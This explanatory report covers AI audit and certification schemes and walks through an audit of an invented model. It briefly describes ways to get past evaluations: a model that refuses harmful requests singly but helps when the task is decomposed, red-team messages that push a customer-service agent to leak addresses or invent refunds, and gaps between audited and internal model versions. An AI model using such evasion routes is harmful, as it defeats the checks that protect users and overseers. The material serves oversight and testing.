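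Critics could object that the institute would then be funded by the industry it oversees. This is less of a problem with a compulsory fee than with a contract, because a developer could not withhold payment after a bad report. Congress would lose some control over spending, but the draft caps the fees at the institute's costs. It would be prudent to base the fees on a developer's size instead of the number of licences or audits, so that the institute had no financial reason to approve more of either.

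In June 2026, the White House reportedly told the institute to stop releasing its assessments. A duty to publish would address this most directly. The June draft requires periodic summaries of audit findings across companies, but no report on each model the institute tests. It also bars the institute from publishing information from a company without that company's consent. Developers would share less without a promise of this kind, and full test reports could help attackers. Congress could still require a short public notice for every completed test. The notice would give the model, the dates, the risks examined and the main conclusion, and explain any omissions.

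The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit or assessment report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials could challenge excessive redactions to a verifier's assessment, but the Under Secretary would decide the dispute. Publication would therefore not depend on the institute's freedom to speak, though a developer could still withhold a good deal as trade secrets if the Under Secretary allowed it.

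## Which audit and certification schemes already exist?

Two states passed audit laws in 2026, but Congress has not passed one. Illinois will make the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California's law regulates auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Britain and Singapore have tried to help a private market in AI checks grow. Companies can also buy certificates for the way they manage AI, or for products built on it.

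### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditors will examine companies' procedures more than the models themselves. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

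Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer needs an auditor if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April 2029. A developer with an equally large model and $400 million in revenue would not need an auditor, but it would still have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

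The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.

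The Act doesn't specify how strong any of these protections must be. As under the White House Accord, the audits therefore confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, promises that two named managers will approve every copy of the weights. An auditor who finds a copy that only one manager approved has found a breach. If Larkfield instead promises "appropriate access controls", far fewer things would count as a breach. Developers can also weaken their promises, though they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

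The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given real authority to the senior people responsible for those controls. A conscientious auditor could use this assessment to criticise a company whose promises are too weak, even if it keeps them. The main finding, however, is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act.

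### Who audits in Illinois, and who sees the report

Illinois will not license or accredit auditors, and each developer chooses and pays its own. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards have existed in accounting for decades but hardly exist yet for frontier models, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what good practice is.

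An auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents that describe how to steal a model's weights, though they also make it harder for an auditor to prove later what it saw. The Act doesn't mention testing the model, and a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents.

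Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in that version. This seems a mistake, because officials have to judge whether a company hid something important, and the Act gives them no clear right to see what it removed.

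A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue, far less than the EU's AI Act allows. Only the attorney general can sue, and this Act does not let anyone stop a release. The published report may therefore worry developers more than the fine, especially if customers and insurers read it.

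The Act also lets the state designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of its own, provided the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could also override the audit requirement before the first audit takes place, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### California's SB 813 lost its certificate

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a scheme in which California's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the reward for certification as civil immunity for harms the model caused. A legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) instead describes a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which is weaker than full immunity because a victim can overcome it with evidence.

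By June 2026 the bill no longer included the certificate and would instead have created a seven-member commission to write standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two levels of standard. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would have recognised systems that went substantially beyond it, using criteria that included reliability and security. Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

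The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, without the commission or the two levels of standard. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

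So California will assess the organisations that evaluate models, but will not define what a safe model is. The organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for designation. The law allows them to charge developers market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but need not report what it found at any company.

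No developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer that chooses an audit gains only a provision that, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the new chapter is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway. The provision also applies whether or not the company passed, so a victim's lawyer could use an audit whose warnings the developer ignored. It is unclear which standards will count, since the agency's main duty is to set criteria for auditors. Much depends on the working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies that the agency must convene to help identify standards.

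The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the law as a voluntary, first-in-the-nation framework. It is probably the first state scheme for designating such organisations, but Illinois had required audits two months earlier. An optional audit with such a small reward will mostly attract developers that already wanted one.

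### A register of auditors

AB 1405, signed the same day, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. The requirement would probably not apply to an audit that a company commissioned only to satisfy a customer or to keep its promise under the White House Accord.

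The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor that registers to pay a fee and provide information that includes its certifications, the laws it audits against, a standard operating procedure and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the state to test those claims before it issues a registration number. Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation, and the state has to publish a notice that it doesn't endorse anyone on the list. Customers may still give a state registration number in an advertisement more weight than it deserves.

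The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not audit its own work. Nobody who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months may take part in the audit, and individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards. The legislature dropped that restriction, so an auditor can write a favorable report and seek a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

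The audit report has to state its scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Without knowing about those gaps, a reader could assume that an audit with no findings had examined everything. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The two states' rules may also conflict. California requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, but Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from removing or copying such documents. A firm that wanted to do one audit for both states would first have to negotiate document retention with its client. However, California's designation could help an auditor show the competence that Illinois requires but does not test.

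### Britain starts with people

The British government has treated AI assurance, its general term for checking and vouching for AI systems, partly as an industry to promote. In September 2025 DSIT published a roadmap for third-party assurance. The government had earlier counted 524 firms in the British assurance market, but buyers had no easy way to tell which firms were good.

In the roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. The government could encourage a scheme to certify or register individual professionals, to certify the processes that assurance firms use, or to accredit the firms. DSIT preferred to start with professionals because it thought AI standards were still too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. A premature scheme could also lock in poor methods. Certifying an AI product would be even harder, because it requires a standard for the product as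 well as competent people to apply it.

DSIT planned to bring together professional bodies, companies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later form the basis of a certification scheme. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

This order is sensible because a competent auditor can adapt to a new model faster than a standards committee can. Its weakness is that well-qualified auditors without common criteria can still disagree about the same developer. Certifying auditors protects buyers from incompetent ones, but it doesn't establish whether a model is secure.

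### Singapore tests applications

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit, in 2022 and made the toolkit open source in 2023. Companies can use it to run technical tests and record how they follow principles such as transparency, safety and fairness. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe. A company that runs the toolkit on its own product is doing a first-party check, even if the report looks official.

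The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore launched in February 2025, added outside testers by matching 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants tested working applications in fields such as finance and health care. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records, for example, needs to know whether the summaries omit anything a doctor would act on, which a general benchmark for the underlying model can't measure.

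The organisers drew four lessons:

- Testers should first work out which failures matter in the particular setting.
- They should not expect suitable test data to exist already, and will often have to create it.
- They should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.
- They can use an AI model to grade answers, but need skill and caution, with people checking the grades.

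The last lesson matches what the international network of institutes found when it tested models in ten languages. The first complicates certification, because if the important failures differ from one hospital or bank to the next, a single certificate for the underlying model will leave out much of what each customer needs to know. The pilot was small and its participants volunteered, so it is better evidence about how to test than about what a typical company would agree to.

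### ISO/IEC 42001 examines a management system

The most established AI-specific certification is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. An organisation seeking certification chooses and pays its own certifier. A national accreditation body can approve the certifier, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers must be able to do.

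The organisation first decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. It then assesses the risks of those activities, selects controls from the standard's list, and gives reasons for any it leaves out. The certifier's auditors then check the documents and look for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate from Schellman, the firm whose chief executive later criticised the White House Accord's rules on auditors. The certificate is useful evidence that the company has procedures and that an accredited outside firm reviewed them. The auditors did not have to measure whether Claude gives reliable answers or helps with a cyberattack. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had a far more dangerous model, provided that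 each assessed its risks and followed its own plan. The public usually sees the certificate and its scope but not the audit report.

An older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, may be more relevant to the theft of model weights. It covers information security management in general, and a certificate could cover the systems where a developer stores its weights if the developer includes them in the scope. The audit still examines how the company manages the risk, and a certificate doesn't show that the company could keep out a capable foreign intelligence agency.

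### A certificate for an AI agent, worked through

Some newer schemes certify products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, introduced a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers subjects including security, reliability, privacy and safety. Certificates last a year, and the scheme combines an audit of the certified company's controls with technical tests at least every quarter.

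Suppose a company called Marlow sells a customer-service agent built on Heron. The auditor reads Marlow's policies and checks, for instance, who can change the agent's instructions. Testers then send the agent 1,000 hostile or confusing messages. Some try to make it reveal another customer's address, and others try to make it promise a refund that Marlow doesn't offer. Twelve succeed, so Marlow adds a filter and limits the agent's access to customer records. In a second round, only one succeeds. If the auditor decides that the remaining weakness is acceptable under the standard, Marlow gets its certificate.

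Two months later Larkfield updates Heron, and the agent starts inventing refund rules again. The next quarterly test may catch this, so customers could be exposed for about a month, whereas with only an annual check they might have been exposed for ten. But nobody involved has visited Larkfield. The certificate covers Marlow's agent and doesn't show whether thieves could copy Heron's weights, or whether Heron would help build a weapon if someone used it without Marlow's filter.

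The scheme's link with insurance gives the insurer a reason to keep the standard strict. An insurer that pays claims loses money if its standard lets bad products through, which is more than most certifiers risk. However, the policy limits those losses, and a company that promotes a standard also benefits when more customers obtain the certificate. The incentive is probably good for common, modest failures like false refunds, but much weaker for a rare catastrophe that would exceed any policy.

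### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could give outsiders much better access than a short test before release. For instance, they could watch how staff respond to a warning and see models the company uses internally but never sells.

In June, Anthropic proposed compulsory independent evaluation for developers of advanced models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal at length. An evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and would get its most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to questions. It would then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified and whether the evaluator disagreed with the main conclusions. It would have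 to protect confidential information, but could otherwise generally publish its concerns, including concerns about the developer's behavior during the review. In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei named four subjects for mandatory testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

These were proposals for a law, and the September commitments need not follow them. If they do, embedded evaluators would examine more of what matters about a frontier model than auditors do for any certificate now on sale. The right to publish is the most important part, because people who work in a company for months may come to see its problems as its staff do, and evaluators who can't publish have little leverage over a company that ignores their advice. The arrangement also depends on the developer's continued goodwill, and Anthropic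 made its commitment in the same month that it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute.

### The schemes compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. Only the Illinois audit is compulsory for developers. "Unconfirmed" means that no reliable figure or published term is available.

| Scheme | Object examined | Criteria | Who approves the examiner | Who pays | What becomes public | Duration | Number so far |
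|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance | The Act and the developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer chooses | The developer | Summary and redacted report | Annual audit | None; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system or model | The auditor's methods; standards still to come | Government Operations Agency | The company assessed | Criteria for auditors; no duty to publish audit results | Not set | None; criteria due by 2028 |
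| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The agency registers auditors but does not test them first | Normally the company audited | The register, not the audit reports | Annual registration fee | None; register due by 2029 |
| British roadmap | The competence of assurance professionals | Code of ethics and skills framework, as planned | Not settled | £11 million of public money for new methods | The roadmap | Not set | No certification scheme confirmed |
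| Singapore's 2025 pilot | AI applications in use | Chosen for each application | No accreditation | Unconfirmed | General lessons and case studies | One-off tests | 17 organisations' applications |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | The international standard | National accreditation bodies | The organisation | Usually the certificate and its scope | Three years, with annual checks | Unconfirmed; Anthropic has held one since January 2025 |
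| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's controls | The scheme's own standard | The scheme's owner | The company | Unconfirmed | One year, with quarterly tests | Unconfirmed |
| Embedded evaluators | A developer and its models | Unconfirmed | Nobody outside the developer, as far as is known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Two developers committed |

A hospital group that wanted assurance about Heron today would have to gather it from several sources. To check security, it could ask whether Larkfield's information-security certificate covers the servers that hold Heron's weights. From 2028 it could also read an Illinois audit, if Larkfield were large enough, but the most useful pages on security would be the most likely to contain redactions. To check reliability, it could ask for tests of the product it meant to buy, on the kind of records its doctors use.

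None of the established schemes would certify that Heron itself is secure or reliable. The agent certificate comes closest on reliability, but it applies to one product built on Heron. The Illinois audit comes closest on model security, but Larkfield would write most of the promises that the auditor checks.

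## How would an audit of a model's security and reliability be carried out?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out a fairly detailed plan for how an auditor could check a frontier model and its developer. The full audits they described did not exist yet, though they thought a few outside reviews had reached the lowest level of auditing in their plan. In one of these, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report.

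The plan is meant for companies that train closed models or greatly extend what existing ones can do. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including unreliable performance), theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues worry most about auditors who are right about the thing they examined and wrong about the company. Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, could mislead an honest auditor in several ways:

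- The auditor tests the public version of Heron, while Larkfield's engineers use an internal version with fewer restrictions.
- Larkfield loosens a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Heron refuses a harmful request in a single chat but helps when other software splits the work into small steps.
- Larkfield guards the interface its customers use but leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected research server.

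Under the plan, auditors would therefore judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is sound advice, but most audits will have to cover less, so readers need to know what an audit left out and how much the auditor accepted without checking.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

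| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, extensive safety documents, computing records, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
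| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

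The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on heavy investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.2% of that revenue. Money is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than finding qualified auditors and getting the developer to give them access.

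The closest thing to AAL-2 so far may be a group of pilots that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models, will work with the company's internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers. Depending on what each assessment needs, these include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce will be on site for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

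The teams have deep access by past standards, but each has a narrow subject. They will study how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. The announced subjects do not include the theft of model weights. Goodfire's work looks closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### From a slogan to two claims

Suppose the hospital group that buys Heron asks for proof that the model is "secure and reliable". An auditor cannot check this until somebody specifies which attackers Heron should be secure against and which tasks it should do reliably. After some argument, Larkfield and the hospital group agree on two claims:

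- **Security.** A criminal group with one employee's stolen password, or one employee acting alone, cannot copy Heron's weights from Larkfield's two main data centres.
- **Reliability.** When the current version of Heron summarises discharge records from the group's eight hospitals, it omits a recorded drug allergy in fewer than 1% of cases.

The security claim does not cover attacks by foreign intelligence services or by employees who conspire with each other. Larkfield may have no defence against either, and the certificate should make this omission obvious. The reliability claim does not cover any other mistake Heron could make, such as getting a dose wrong.

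Security and reliability claims need different evidence. Reliability is an average over a known set of tasks, so an auditor can estimate it from a sample. An attacker looks for the weakest point and keeps using it, so the average result of attempted break-ins is a poor measure of security. If Heron wrote excellent summaries but was easy to steal, a single score for both would hide the weak security.

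The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims, test them with independent methods or supply missing expertise. The hospital group most needs an assessment that uses independent methods, because Larkfield's own tests already support the claims.

### Criteria first, then the auditor

The auditor should write down the criteria before seeing any results. For Heron, that means defining an omission, fixing the number of records and deciding how many failures to allow. The criteria should also cover illegible records, since Larkfield will be tempted to blame an awkward failure on a bad scan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and methods instead of just confirming the ones a company prefers.

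No test can show how many missed allergies a hospital should tolerate, so the hospital group has to set the 1% limit itself, preferably by finding out how often its doctors miss allergies now. The report should say who set the limit.

To keep the auditor independent, the plan sets rules on shares, fees and job moves that resemble those in the Illinois and California laws, though team members other than the lead auditor could keep shares in the developer if they disclosed them. The firm would also keep consulting separate from auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some qualified people come from AI companies and cannot quickly sell their shares.

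An auditor should also not depend on one client for too much of its income. Other professions often set the warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below it, because there are so few frontier developers. They would consider a higher limit for AI, which is realistic but would weaken protection where auditors will depend most on their clients.

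### Access without leaks

During an audit, Larkfield does not want its weights or training methods to leak, and the auditor does not want Larkfield to see the test records, because engineers could train Heron on them. Auditors therefore usually work in a controlled environment, such as a locked room at Larkfield with monitored computers, where they can run tests that Larkfield's staff cannot watch. Larkfield should also promise not to keep the test material or train on it. The auditor can plant distinctive strings of text in the records and later check whether Heron has learned them.

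Software may eventually protect both the developer and the tester better than a locked room does. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that runs a test while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its report by hiding its worst records.

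OpenAI's pilots show how much a developer and its assessors have to negotiate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics made similar complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx noted that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

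The table places internal messages about safety at AAL-3, so a pilot without them can still qualify as AAL-2. The complaint about their absence is stronger when judged by Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access", because employees can read those messages.

### Testing the security claim

The auditor first reads Larkfield's access rules and its list of people who may handle the weights, and then interviews staff to learn whether they follow the rules. Next, the auditor checks the servers' records. The list has nine names, but the servers accept eleven accounts. One of the extra accounts belongs to a backup program and the other to an engineer who left in the spring. The auditor had found no sign of the engineer's account in the documents or interviews.

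The auditor then hires penetration testers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, to act as the criminals in the claim. They get one ordinary employee's password and two weeks. If they reach the weights, they try to copy out a dummy file of the same size, to test Larkfield's limit of 100 megabits a second on outgoing traffic. At that speed, two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to copy, which gives the staff time to respond to an alarm.

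The speed limit does not stop an employee who can plug in a storage drive, so to check the second part of the claim the auditor has to inspect the building, the locks and the rules on working alone.

A failed break-in is useful evidence, but it shows only that these testers did not succeed in two weeks. Better testers, or the same testers with more time, might have succeeded. The opinion should therefore describe the attack and the testers' resources. The auditor also needs to understand which defence stopped them, because if they got through three layers and failed at the last one, Larkfield is in a weaker position than the result suggests.

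### How many clean trials does reliability take?

For the reliability claim, the auditor randomly selects discharge records that mention a drug allergy. Heron summarises each one, and a doctor checks whether the summary includes the allergy.

Suppose Heron fails with probability p on each record, independently of the others. It then succeeds on one record with probability 1 − p, and on n records in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a clean run long enough that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would achieve it by luck at most 5% of the time:

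(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative.

For p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 records without a failure. For p = 0.001, it is 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. The 95% means that the method passes a model that is too unreliable at most 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being good enough.

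For small p, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. Showing that some disaster happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million failure-free trials. Auditors will have to support such claims mainly with evidence about safeguards.

A good model can also fail a test that allows no failures. If Heron's true failure rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would pass a 299-record test only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would pass only 74% of the time. Heron's auditor reduces this problem by choosing a larger test, with 473 records and at most one failure allowed. A model at the 1% limit still passes this test less than 5% of the time, but a model at 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

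The auditor has to choose the number of records before the test. One failure in 299 records supports only an upper limit of about 1.6% on the failure rate, and the auditor cannot then keep adding records until the result supports the 1% claim. That would give the model extra chances to pass, as would allowing repeat attempts. If Larkfield could take the 299-record test three times and keep the best result, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 14% of the time.

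### Repeated records, new tasks and updates

The calculation assumes that each record is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose an auditor takes 23 real records and rewrites each in 13 ways, which also makes 299. If Heron always responds the same way to all 13 versions of a record, the auditor has only 23 separate trials. Twenty-three trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 12%.

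Versions of the same record will usually be partly alike. A common approximation from survey statistics is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per record and ρ measures how similar their results are. With m = 13 and ρ = 0.25, the divisor is 4, so the 299 trials count as about 75 independent ones and support a limit of roughly 4%. Independent records from eight hospitals therefore provide more evidence than a long list of paraphrases, though paraphrases are much easier to produce.

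The result also applies only to the kind of record in the sample. Suppose the auditor tested Heron on typed records, and a year later a fifth of the hospitals' records are scans of handwriting. If Heron misses 1% of allergies in typed records and 10% in scans, its overall failure rate is now 2.8%, even though the auditor's calculation was correct for the records tested.

This is a general problem with testing AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said it was very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system or a group of agents. A narrow claim about allergies in discharge records avoids some of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer several narrow claims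 to a broad one.

An update to the model's weights causes a more basic problem. The 473 summaries came from the old version, so they give no statistical guarantee about the new one. The two versions may well behave alike, but that is an assumption about Larkfield's engineering, and the auditor would need evidence for it.

### Awkward evidence and the written opinion

Heron omits an allergy in one of 473 summaries. Larkfield argues that this case should not count because the record was badly formatted. The auditor's rules excluded only illegible records, so the failure counts, but Heron still passes because the plan allowed for one failure.

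The security evidence is harder to judge. The penetration testers failed to reach the weights in the two data centres, but while checking how Larkfield uses its computers, the auditor finds a third copy of Heron on a research server that 60 people can use. The claim mentions only the two data centres, so it is technically true, but a certificate that left out the third copy would still mislead the hospital group. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an audit in cases like this. Larkfield can delete the copy and let the auditor confirm it, or accept a report that describes the copy prominently.

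An auditor may also have too much evidence to read. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI's systems after the July attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors will probably still have to use AI, since no team can read millions of log entries. They should check a random sample of the AI's work by hand and report the error rate.

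The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. The auditor records the developer's comments and any changes, so readers can see whether pressure from the developer softened a finding.

The opinion then states the scope, the exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them. It also lists any reservations and recommended repairs. For Heron it might read as follows:

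- **Security, AAL-2.** Testers with one stolen password and two weeks did not obtain the weights, and one employee acting alone could not have removed them unnoticed. Larkfield has deleted an unprotected third copy and closed a former employee's account. The auditor did not assess attacks by governments or by several employees together.
- **Reliability, AAL-2.** The tested version omitted one allergy in 473 randomly chosen records. This supports a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for typed discharge records from the eight hospitals.

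The board receives the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The auditor needs some protection against heavy cuts. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are a useful example. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

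Those terms are more restrictive about what employees reveal in conversation. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but asking for confirmation also alerts the company to what its staff have told the auditors.

### What reopens the audit

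The audit report should list the events that suspend an opinion until the auditor has reviewed it. Many events affect only one of the two claims, security or reliability, because they depend on different things.

| Event | Security opinion | Reliability opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield retrains Heron | Stands, if the new weights stay under the same controls | Lapses until a new test |
| Larkfield moves Heron to a third data centre | Covers only the old sites | Stands, if the configuration is identical |
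| Larkfield lets Heron run programs | Needs a review, since Heron could become a way in | Needs a new test |
| The hospitals add handwritten records | Stands | Does not cover the new records |
| A thief obtains an administrator's password | Suspended, because the claim assumed an ordinary one | Stands, unless someone altered the model |
| Doctors report several missed allergies in a week | Stands | Suspended during an investigation |

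Larkfield has to report most of these events to the auditor, who at AAL-2 largely depends on Larkfield's honesty. One partial safeguard is to record a statistical signature of the tested model's answers and compare it with the answers customers receive. A mismatch would show that Larkfield had changed something. Researchers do not yet know how reliably this method detects changes, especially changes to the instructions and filters around a model.

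### How long can a certificate last?

If Larkfield updates Heron every month, a twelve-month certificate for one version applies to the product on sale for only about one of those months. Larkfield could freeze the version the hospital group uses, and for some medical tasks that may be the best choice. But a frozen version would not receive fixes, including security fixes.

Brundage and colleagues would check each part of the system more or less often depending on how fast it changes. An auditor might examine governance and the security of buildings once or twice a year, review each new model or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the model's settings and behaviour continuously. The certificate would stay valid only while its conditions held. Under this approach, the security half of Heron's certificate could reasonably last a year, subject to the events in the table, while the reliability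 half should expire when the version changes.

A weaker alternative is to certify Larkfield's process, with the auditor confirming that Larkfield runs the agreed test before every update and withholds any version that fails. The certificate could remain valid through twelve updates, but the hospital group would be relying on Larkfield to test its own updates between the auditor's visits.

If a doctor needs five minutes to check a summary, repeating the independent test every month takes an hour of a doctor's time per record each year, or 473 hours for the 473-record test. A clean test against the stricter 0.1% limit takes 2,995 hours a year, more than a full-time job. The auditor also needs new records each month, because Larkfield will learn from the failures it has to fix.

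Repeated testing also gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose twelve monthly versions all have a failure rate of 1%. Each has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes during the year could be as high as 46%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor would have to require about 540 records with no failures every month instead of 299.

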